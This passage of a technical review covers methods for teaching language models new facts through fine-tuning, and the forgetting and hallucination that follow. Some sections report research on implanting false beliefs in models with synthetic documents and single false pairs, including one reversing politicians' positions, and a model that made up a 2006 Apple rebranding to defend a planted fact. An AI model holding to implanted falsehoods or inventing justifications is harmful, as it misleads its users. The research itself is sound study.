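On the Wikipedia passages, the model without further training scored 91.4% with the passage in its prompt, so SPA had almost no room left to improve. SPA used 120 million tokens, 4,000 times the length of the passages. With that much text, the form of the text made little difference. SPA led pairs by 1.6 points, about as much as chance could produce with 974 questions.

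Scores differed more between methods on the stories, but the EntiGraph score can't be compared fairly with the others. It comes from the original study, in which GPT-4 Turbo expanded the stories into 455 million tokens, while a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the other texts. With 27 million tokens, switching the generator from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-4 Turbo raised the score for pairs from 47.5% to 53.0%. This gain doesn't fit well with Han and colleagues' finding that a stronger generator barely improves pairs, though they compared different generators.

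EntiGraph is still a strong method for documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* found that accuracy on the stories rose log-linearly up to 455 million tokens, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the method gave 80% of the improvement a model gets from having the stories available when it answers. Plain rephrasing of the same stories soon stopped helping.

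Using varied prompts seems to account for part of SPA's success. With 22 million tokens about the Wikipedia passages, all seven prompts together scored 87.7%. The best single prompt, for implications, scored 85.5%, and the prompt for question-answer pairs scored 84.7%. Tang and colleagues found a smaller set of prompts that scored 88.2%, but it did slightly worse than all seven on the stories, so prompts chosen by testing on one collection may not be the best for another.

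SPA also raised scores on questions that need facts from several news articles, from 60.9% to 86.6% for one model and from 73.2% to 88.4% for another. The untrained models' high scores suggest that many of the questions were easy to guess, and some of the generated texts may already have stated the combined facts. This may be why these results look better than those on combining trained facts in the previous section.

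### Learning from the documents with few or no pairs

Generating hundreds of times the original text is expensive, and two groups at IBM, with several members in common, looked for ways to avoid it. DKL keeps the original documents as the main training text and adds pairs amounting to only half as many words. It relies on the fact that developers often release a model in two versions, a base version that has only had pretraining and an instruct version that has also learned to follow instructions. Training the instruct version on plain documents can damage that skill. DKL therefore trains an adapter on the base version and adds it to the instruct version:

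new parameters = instruct parameters + α × change learned from the documents

The factor α is between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose it by testing several values. The adapter works on the instruct version because the base and instruct versions are closely related. During training, the researchers also gave the base version the instruct version's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input) so that the adapter would fit the instruct version.

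The results for Mistral 7B on one manual and on ten articles from QuALITY were:

| Material | Test | Untrained | PA-RAG | DKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Closed-book | 53.7% | 64.2% | 73.8% |
| Manual | With retrieval | 71.8% | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Manual | When retrieval failed | 54.2% | 74.1% | 79.3% |
| Articles | Closed-book | 17.6% | 10.8% | 25.8% |
| Articles | With retrieval | 50.4% | 38.8% | 54.6% |

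Training on the manual took about 7 minutes with DKL and 43 with PA-RAG, the pair-based method described earlier.

On the articles, PA-RAG left the model worse than before training. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues attribute this to uneven coverage. One article describes public backlash as a short-term risk of AI and the loss of human skills as a long-term risk. The generator wrote several questions about the backlash but only one about the loss of skills. When asked about long-term risks, models trained on such pairs often answered with short-term ones, even with the right passage in the prompt. Similarly, a model trained on 22 pairs about the Tarn P4's seal interval and one about its inlet pressure might answer questions about pressure with "1,800". Continued pretraining avoids this because the model is trained on every sentence equally often.

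But the two methods differ in more than their use of documents or pairs. PA-RAG trains with passages in the prompt, which can weaken closed-book learning, and the researchers stopped training early for PA-RAG but not for DKL. The results support giving each fact a quota of pairs more strongly than they support abandoning pairs.

In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) train on the original documents, without generated text, and replace some of the input tokens at random. The model might be given "Replace the violin every 1,800 operating hours" and still have to predict the original next token at each position. The selection of replaced tokens changes on every pass, so the model can't rely on memorising one exact sequence of words.

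On documents about 24 invented companies, the method compared well with more expensive ones. The cost is in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of arithmetic operations and includes generating the text:

| Training text | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 20 | 13.6% |
| Original documents with tokens masked | 30 | 27.6% |
| Paraphrases | 198 | 27.4% |
| EntiGraph documents | 295 | 36.1% |
| Paraphrases with tokens masked | 297 | 43.4% |
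| EntiGraph documents with tokens masked | 295 | 53.1% |

Masking replaces a token with a blank instead of a random word. It matched paraphrasing at about 15% of the cost, and it helped with both generated text and original documents. These results are for Mistral 7B, and the benefit was much smaller for the larger Qwen3 14B. Across four collections, Mistral's average rose from 17.6% to 27.7% with random replacement, while Qwen3 14B's rose from 17.8% to 19.9% with masking. The study didn't test question-answer pairs, so its results don't establish whether corrupted documents can replace them.

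Scores from separate studies cannot fill that gap either, because they are not directly comparable. The untrained Mistral model scored 53.7% on the IBM manual in the DKL study and 25.6% in Pulivarthi and colleagues' study, which used a different judge model.

### Choosing a method

Training is seldom the best first choice for a single manual. The invented Tarn P4 manual, at 50,000 tokens, would fit in the prompt of many current models, and retrieval would need only a small index. Training makes more sense if the model has to answer many questions quickly or without long prompts. Tang and colleagues' results on short passages suggest that a trained model can be nearly as accurate as one that reads the text.

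For a few hundred documents, the best-supported method is to train on a mixture of question-answer pairs and rewritten documents. Han and colleagues' results suggest that generating at least a hundred times as much text as the originals contain would give roughly the accuracy of retrieval. If that would take too much compute, corrupting the input takes little and is easy to try.

Very large collections are harder. Xu and colleagues tested their method, RING, on 170,000 news documents with 342 million tokens. At Han and colleagues' rate of 142 times the original, this collection would need about 49 billion generated tokens, some 70 times as many as in their largest run. RING instead stores the documents in a separate part of the model and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to recall the right passage. On the English questions, with models of two sizes, the results were:

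| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% |
| Best retrieval system | 39.5% | 38.3% |

RING began its answer after 0.4 seconds with the smaller model, compared with about 4 seconds for the best retrieval system. None of the scores is high, but a specialised training method can evidently compete with retrieval at this scale. Ordinary fine-tuning scored much lower.

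How often the facts change matters at least as much as how many there are. Updating a trained model means writing and checking new pairs, training again and repeating the tests, and the model may still give the old answer. Xu and colleagues say this is why RING suits fairly stable collections. For the Tarn P4, one sensible approach would be to train the model on how the pump works and why its seal is fluorocarbon, and to retrieve service intervals and prices.

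Anyone who needs to cite a source should use retrieval, whether or not the model has also been trained on the material. A mechanic looking up a pressure limit, for example, should be able to see the page it comes from. Xu and colleagues warn that RING can paraphrase or distort the passages it recalls, and they suggest adding external checks where citations must be exact.

Training a model that also uses retrieval helps most when the search often fails. In the DKL tests on the manual, the search failed on more than 40% of the questions, judging by the averages, and training plus retrieval scored 14.8 points higher than retrieval alone. If the search had failed on only 10%, the same accuracies would give a gain of about 8 points. Engineers can measure the failure rate with a few hundred typical questions before paying for training. A better search may be the cheaper improvement.

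## What the model loses while it learns

Unlike retrieval, training on question-answer pairs can cause factual forgetting, in which a model gets facts wrong after fine-tuning that it stated correctly before. It usually gives the wrong answer as fluently as it gave the right one, so users see a hallucination. For example, a model that has just learned the Tarn P4's seal interval might start giving wrong intervals for pumps it used to get right.

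### Slow gains and steady losses

In a 2024 experiment, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of question-answer pairs with different shares of unknown facts, as classified by SLiCK. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest.

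A linear formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On types of question that weren't in the training data, unknown examples lowered accuracy less than half as much, but the relationship was just as regular.

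These accuracies are low partly because the test included facts that the model had never known. The damage is easier to see on questions about HighlyKnown facts. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of these questions correctly at its best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained for 50 passes on HighlyKnown facts alone answered 98.4% correctly, so training for that long isn't harmful in itself.

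In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original data caused no such collapse, and accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

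Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, reduced the final loss of old knowledge but didn't prevent the early collapse. One likely reason is that a fact the model still answers correctly produces almost no training loss, so replaying it barely changes the parameters until forgetting has begun. Examples about the new people produce large training losses from the start because the model makes confident wrong predictions about them.

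Zucchet and colleagues looked for the damage in the two main parts of each layer. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately and seems to store many of the facts. The attention part hardly changed during fine-tuning. A toy network with no attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that the new facts were corrupting the facts already stored in the feed-forward part.

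### 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models in 2026. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. The facts were of a few simple kinds, such as which country a place is in. The test used other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds, held out of training.

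The main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, learned the question format in the first pass or two, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the unknown facts than without them.

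Accuracy fell more on facts that the models had answered less reliably before training. On MaybeKnown facts, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%, and the two larger models lost 18 to 19 points. Even training only on well-known facts cut the smallest model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained only some parts of the smallest model and kept the rest fixed:

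| Parts trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | Not applicable | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Training smaller groups of feed-forward parameters gave intermediate results. With one group, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and held-out accuracy stayed at 91.8%. With another, it learned 24.2% and accuracy stayed at 88.3%. Across all these variants, models that learned more new facts also lost more old ones.

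### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues tested three possible causes of the forgetting:

- Habit: training rewards the model for answering every question, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows.
- Capacity: the model has limited room, and new facts push out old ones.
- Interference: learning a fact about one thing also changes the model's answers about things it represents similarly.

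To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If habit is the cause, both kinds should do similar damage, since both teach the model to answer questions about places absent from its earlier training. The damage should also be similar if capacity is the cause, because a million facts take up room whatever the places are called. Only if interference is the cause should the name-like places do more harm.

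The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, it lost 39 points on the held-out facts. With identifiers, it lost 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand to a million. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the loss depended on the resemblance between the places rather than the form of the answers.

A graded version used 10,000 facts and replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before training, the researchers measured how closely the model's hidden states for these names resembled those for real cities:

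| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out the other two explanations in general. The test probably used only a small fraction of the model's capacity. Choosing among 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, so a million answers take 7.6 million bits, while 1.5 billion parameters might hold 3 billion bits at the earlier estimate of 2 bits each. The model could also have learned a separate habit for identifiers, because they look very different from place names. The graded series makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

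Because of interference, training a model on a pump manual probably puts its knowledge of similar pumps most at risk. A test for forgetting should therefore cover other pumps the model knew about before training, as well as general knowledge such as capital cities.

### How one fact can overwrite another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model as an associative memory, which links each subject to an answer. The subject has a key, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and every possible answer gets a score for that key. The answer with the highest score wins. Training on a new fact raises the score of its answer, and some of the increase spills over to other subjects:

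change in an answer's score for the old subject = push from the new fact × overlap of the two keys

Suppose a model correctly gives the Tarn P6's seal interval as 2,400 operating hours, because the P6's score is 3.0 for "2,400" and 2.5 for "1,800". (All these numbers are invented.) Training on the Tarn P4 then raises the P4's score for "1,800" by 1.0. If the two pumps' keys have an overlap of 0.7, the P6's score for "1,800" rises by 0.7 to 3.2, and the model gives the wrong interval for the P6. If the overlap were 0.1, that score would rise only to 2.6, and the model would still give the correct interval.

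When a model learns many facts, their pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. The remaining disturbance still grows with the number of facts, and the chance of forgetting depends on how it compares with the old answer's lead:

chance of forgetting = g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is the old answer's lead over the closest competing answer, η is the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), and d is the number of values in a key. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The function g falls as the value in the brackets rises. An old fact is therefore safer if its answer had a large lead, and less safe if the new facts are numerous or similar to it. Doubling the overlap has the same effect on S as quadrupling the number of new facts.

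The formula doesn't fit the measured similarities if they are taken as the overlaps. A million identifiers at 0.45 would make S about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places at 0.71 would make it about 5,000, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but here even that prediction is wrong. This may be because much of the similarity is common to all subjects and does little harm when the new answers are spread over many countries.

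That explanation draws on *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which found that some forgetting reverses itself. The researchers trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details resembled only group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and later declined slowly. When the new people resembled both groups, recall declined slowly from the start.

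In the first case, all the new answers came from the same part of the vocabulary, so training shifted every subject's hidden state in the same direction, towards those answers. This hid the facts about group A without erasing them. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift made them harder to predict, and training reversed it. Changes specific to each fact kept accumulating and caused the slow decline. Subtracting the shared shift from a small model removed the collapse. In an ordinary pretrained model, removing one direction from each parameter update restored old facts, but further training alone restored them only when the new subjects contained no clue to their answers.

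A single test partway through training can therefore make the damage look worse than it will be at the end, so it helps to test several saved versions of the model. If the old facts are only hidden, brief training on a few old examples may restore them.

### Which kinds of fact do most harm

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the damage by type of knowledge. They invented people, gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model about some of them before the experiment. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four types of fact. In each run, the questions about one type covered people the model did not know, and the questions about the other three covered people it knew.

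Accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell by about 54% compared with a model fine-tuned only on known people. (All falls here are relative, so a fall from 50% to 25% counts as 50%.) Accuracy on the other three types fell by less than 3% on average, probably because training still included known examples of them. Accuracy on real facts from Wikidata, an open database, fell by about 18%, from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%.

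Types made up entirely of unknown facts did the most harm. Accuracy declined gradually when the researchers made a small share of one type unknown and kept the rest, but it fell sharply when they made the same share unknown and removed the known examples of that type. A collection of pump manuals might well have this problem, because every seal interval in it could be new to the model. Adding some service intervals that the model already knows, even for other machines, is a simple precaution.

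The damage also spread more through shared wording than through shared meaning. Training on a reasoning task with unknown facts lowered accuracy on that task by 25.6%. It lowered accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Varying the wording of the training pairs might therefore reduce the damage to any one form of question, though the experiment didn't test that.

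Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the name in the question after learning unknown facts. A training penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs steady reduced the forgetting. The drop in attention seems to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention stayed stable. But Zucchet and colleagues used a small model trained only on biographies and fine-tuned it on more biographies, while Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a general model on questions. Fine-tuning may damage both attention and other parts of the model, in proportions that depend on the training.

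### New facts in the wrong places

New facts can also turn up in answers to unrelated questions, as when FineTuneBench's models repeated the baseball temperature for future games. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this effect priming. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, they studied it with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, and trained a model on one text at a time.

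One text claimed that the colour most associated with joy is vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the keyword's probability after unrelated openings, such as "The color of sand typically is", before and after training:

priming score = average of (probability after training / probability before training)

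A high score doesn't always mean a wrong answer. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will still rarely use the word.

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its training text before learning that text. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand and rare when it was higher. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce this pattern, even when they were 20 training steps apart. Engineers can therefore look for risky pairs before training by checking the probability the model assigns to each answer.

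Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. The first adds text that leads up to the surprising word, so that the word is less surprising when it appears. If a manual said that a pump's impeller was made of pearwood, the added text might say first that the material is organic, then that it is a wood, and then that it comes from a fruit tree. The method cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in two other small models, and the models still learned the original text.

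The second method discards the largest 8% of the parameter changes. It cut the median score in PaLM 2 by 96%, and the model lost little of the new text and got no worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. The researchers couldn't explain why it works. Nearly all their experiments added a single text, so the results don't show how the methods would perform with thousands of pairs.

### Self-distillation

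The most effective remedy in Kaplan and colleagues' tests was self-distillation. The prompt distillation described earlier uses a teacher that can read the source passage, in order to add knowledge. Here the teacher has no passage and doesn't know the new facts. It is a frozen copy of the model from early in training, and its purpose is to keep the rest of the model's behaviour steady. The loss has two terms:

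L = L(answer) + λ Σ p(teacher) log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

The first term is the usual loss on the pair, and the second is the measure of difference used in prompt distillation. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on the full set with λ set to 1.

It may seem odd that a model can learn a fact while a teacher that doesn't know it holds it back. Suppose the teacher is asked about the Tarn P4's seal interval and gives "2,000" a probability of 0.6, "1,500" 0.3 and "1,800" 0.1, with each number counted as one token. If the two terms have equal weight, the total loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and certainty about the right answer. That gives "1,800" 0.55, "2,000" 0.30 and "1,500" 0.15. The right answer now comes first, and the two wrong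 ones keep their old ratio. (The researchers also adjusted how sharply the probabilities were compared, which changes these numbers a little.)

With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Limiting changes to the parameters helped much less. These are the best results for each method on the smallest model:

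| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the earlier parameters | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same penalty, weighted by each parameter's importance | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA at rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

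A limit on the parameters controls how much the model changes, but not which answers gain or lose probability. A further test supports this explanation. Matching only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as matching all of them, while matching 76 random tokens didn't help. It seems most important to preserve the probabilities of the likely alternatives.

The method also worked on the two larger models, where held-out accuracy stayed at about 95%. On 15,000 general instructions and responses, ordinary fine-tuning left the smallest model 7.4 points below the highest score in any run, and self-distillation left it 1.7 points below. Comparing with the highest score exaggerates both drops, and the test had only 229 facts. Relative to its score before training, the model lost 2.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and gained 3.1 with self-distillation.

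The main drawback is that training requires a second copy of the model in memory, which has to process every training example. By the earlier formula for estimating computation, this adds about a third to the total. Setting λ too high also slows learning. At 1.5, the model needed considerably more passes to learn the new facts.

### The price of the other remedies

Early stopping and filtering out unknown facts both work by keeping the model from learning new facts. Gekhman and colleagues' models had learned few of the unknown facts when they reached their best test scores. These methods are fine for teaching a format but useless for teaching the contents of a pump manual, where the unknown facts are the reason for training.

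Freezing the feed-forward layers has the same drawback and may not reliably prevent forgetting. In one appendix, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block still caused forgetting, and that full protection came only from training a single matrix within it. They are discussing the larger models there, but the detailed results they refer to show that training the whole block did as well as training any single matrix.

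Replay lets the model learn new facts, but it mostly protects the facts it repeats. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training set consisted of known facts, and the model still lost 15 points on other known facts of the same kinds. The timing of the examples may matter more. Dang and colleagues put known facts at the end of training, making up 5% to 20% of the data. This protected old facts much better than mixing the same examples in throughout. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The method also helped with types of fact that the final examples didn't cover. An engineer who tries this should check that the model still knows the new facts after the last stage.

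The original training data may not be available for replay, as *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. To find facts to replay instead, engineers can ask the model questions with known answers and keep those it gets right, including some it gets right only sometimes. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training on MaybeKnown facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts at the best stopping point, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was almost the same either way. To preserve general behaviour, the model can write its own examples, as in PA-RAG. *InstructReplay* (2026), which replays assistant replies during factual fine-tuning, cites evidence that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting than training on answers from elsewhere.

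Even careful selection of training facts doesn't prevent all losses. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2 7B with LoRA on MaybeKnown facts only. Of 34,426 HighlyKnown facts, 3,192 (about 9%) dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, compared with about 1% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these changes are chance variation between tests. The researchers then added a second stage, in which they trained the model on facts that had become MaybeKnown and replayed some of the HighlyKnown ones.

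### Larger models

The largest model of known size in these experiments had 32 billion parameters. Dang and colleagues left models of 70 billion parameters or more for later work, and Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation only on models of up to 8 billion. None of the studies tested forgetting in a current leading model.

Larger models didn't forget less in Dang and colleagues' experiments, although there are reasons to expect that they would. Their keys contain more numbers, which reduces interference in the associative-memory formula, and they tend to give common facts higher probabilities. Accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell by about 54% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 81% in the 8-billion one and 74% in the 32-billion one. The larger models trained for fewer passes at a lower learning rate, so these figures don't show that size makes forgetting worse, but they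 also give no evidence that it solves the problem.

Reasoning might matter more than model size. Kaplan and colleagues tested only models that answer without thinking first, and they suggest that some forgotten facts may still be stored but hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall stored facts, so it might help them recall some of these too. Testing this would require asking a reasoning model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, with thinking on and off.

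## When the model is confident and wrong

A model trained on pairs can forget things it used to answer correctly, but it can also be wrong about things it never knew. It may have learned a false pair, or a user may ask about something no pair covers, such as the inlet pressure of a Tarn P5 (another invented pump).

### How firmly a model holds a false fact

Training makes the model more likely to give the answer in each pair, whether that answer is true or false. If a pair gives the Tarn P4's seal interval as 1,080 operating hours instead of 1,800 and screening misses the error, the model learns the wrong interval.

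In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts to test how deeply the models would believe them. For each of 24 false facts, a generator wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents for one fact at a time, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They say a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as it does with facts from pretraining.

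One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test indirect use, the researchers asked the model to program a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the fact, and having a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

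Most of the false facts passed both kinds of test. In the debates, the trained models often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning hardly helped in a repeat of the experiment with the reasoning model Qwen3 32B, which changed sides partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

The researchers also used probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to check whether the hidden states for a false fact looked like those for true statements. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the false facts as true. A stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted false facts from true ones, caught most of them but missed the most plausible:

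| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Caught |
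| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Caught |

Obvious falsehoods were also the least robust when the model was challenged. They contradict much of what it learned in pretraining, and it can use that knowledge when asked to look for mistakes. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Before training, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each false fact in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted how well the model would adopt the fact, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests.

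Errors in pairs about an uncommon machine are likely to be plausible. If the model has never read about a pump, nothing in pretraining contradicts an interval of 1,080 hours. An interval of 18 hours would conflict more with what the model learned in pretraining, but a reviewer would probably have noticed that error anyway.

Warnings in the training text don't reliably stop a model from learning false claims. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief only in obvious falsehoods, although the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked about them. Making the people and institutions in the documents more or less credible had no clear effect either. An engineer therefore can't rely on a caveat to make doubtful pairs safe to include, or expect the model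 to trust the official manual over a forum post.

### False facts taught with pairs

Most of that evidence comes from documents, but Slocum and colleagues also tried generated conversations in which a user asks for help and the reply states the false fact. Training on the replies alone, as is usual with question-answer pairs, implanted the facts less well than documents did. Including the users' messages in the loss made conversations as effective as documents. The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on conversations, which implanted the false facts very strongly in the largest model. But the replies were long and persuasive, and the one about cakes gives several invented reasons for baking at 450 °F.

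Short answers seem to have a shallower effect. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, trained models on one false pair at a time, each reversing a politician's documented position. A judge model gave an answer 0 if it didn't state the expected position, 1 if it stated the position without consistent evidence, and 2 if the evidence supported it. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA:

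| Question | Position expected | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | False | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| User objects that the answer is wrong | False | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Same politician, another issue | True | 1.73 | 0.04 |
| Another politician, same issue | True | 1.74 | 0.01 |

The model repeated the false position but could hardly ever support it. It chose the false position in 61% of multiple-choice questions, but in only 1% when it had to analyse the evidence first and the analysis had to agree with its choice. The damage to related facts was far worse, as the model almost never gave the true position on a related question after learning one false pair. Training on a single pair is an extreme case, and a varied set would probably do less damage to related facts.

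The two studies together suggest that variety and supporting detail make a false fact harder to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues found that using more kinds of document made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly increased indirect use of the false fact. Varied wordings, explained answers and rewritten documents, which help a model learn true facts, will therefore also entrench the generator's mistakes.

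However, Slocum and colleagues' false facts usually took hold after 1 to 5 million tokens, while ten short pairs contain a few hundred. A model should need much less text to learn a figure for an unfamiliar pump, because it has no earlier knowledge to override, but ten wrong pairs probably won't produce a belief as robust as the one about cakes.

A model that has accepted a false fact may invent an explanation when a user challenges it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt contained, which was then told that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user pointed out that Apple's history page lists Cupertino in 1976, the model made up a 2006 rebranding to explain the discrepancy. Similarly, a mechanic who quotes the rating plate on a pump might get a fluent explanation of why the plate is misleading.

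### The habit of answering

A generator writes questions about passages that contain the answers, so nearly every pair could reinforce the habit of answering.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early account of the problem in 2023. As Porwal and colleagues summarise it, adding knowledge in fine-tuning is like adding nodes to a graph of the model's knowledge, and the links to those nodes may be weak. Fine-tuning then trains the model to give answers that the rest of its knowledge doesn't support, which is also what it does when it guesses.

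Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how a model answers when it doesn't know. They reason that if the model can't connect an unfamiliar training question with its answer, it can still lower the loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. Its best "blind guess" is then the mix of answers in the unfamiliar training examples, and its answers to users' unfamiliar questions should follow the same mix.

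To check this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the options. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

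They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first learned the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second learned to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained to give that answer equally often, but to randomly chosen questions. It declined at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

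Suppose a model trains on pairs about 200 pumps, half of which have a maximum inlet pressure of 6 bar. Asked about the Tarn P5, it will probably answer 6 bar, because that is the best guess for a pump it knows nothing about. The name makes confusion with the Tarn P4 likely too. Dang and colleagues' finding that models pay less attention to the name in a question after learning new facts may be part of the reason. (The last section's evidence that habit alone doesn't explain forgetting concerns facts the model once knew. It doesn't rule out a habit of guessing about unknown ones.)

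Training on false facts can also make a model worse at recognising that something doesn't exist. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether Qwen3 8B could tell real things from fictional ones by name. Before training, the model gave invented names, such as "Ondari River", a 0.8% probability of being real. After training on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, that probability rose to 34.3%, averaged over 25 models each trained on a different fact. The models' confidence in real things barely changed. New but true facts might have the same effect, since the model can't tell a newly launched pump from an invented one, but the study didn't test this.

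Fine-tuned models can also add claims that nobody asked for, any of which could be wrong. In Porwal and colleagues' test, the answers averaged 86 words, while the reference answers averaged 48.

### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep guessing when unsure because the usual tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention (declining to answer because the model doesn't know), and the tenth gave partial credit at most. The journal version is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

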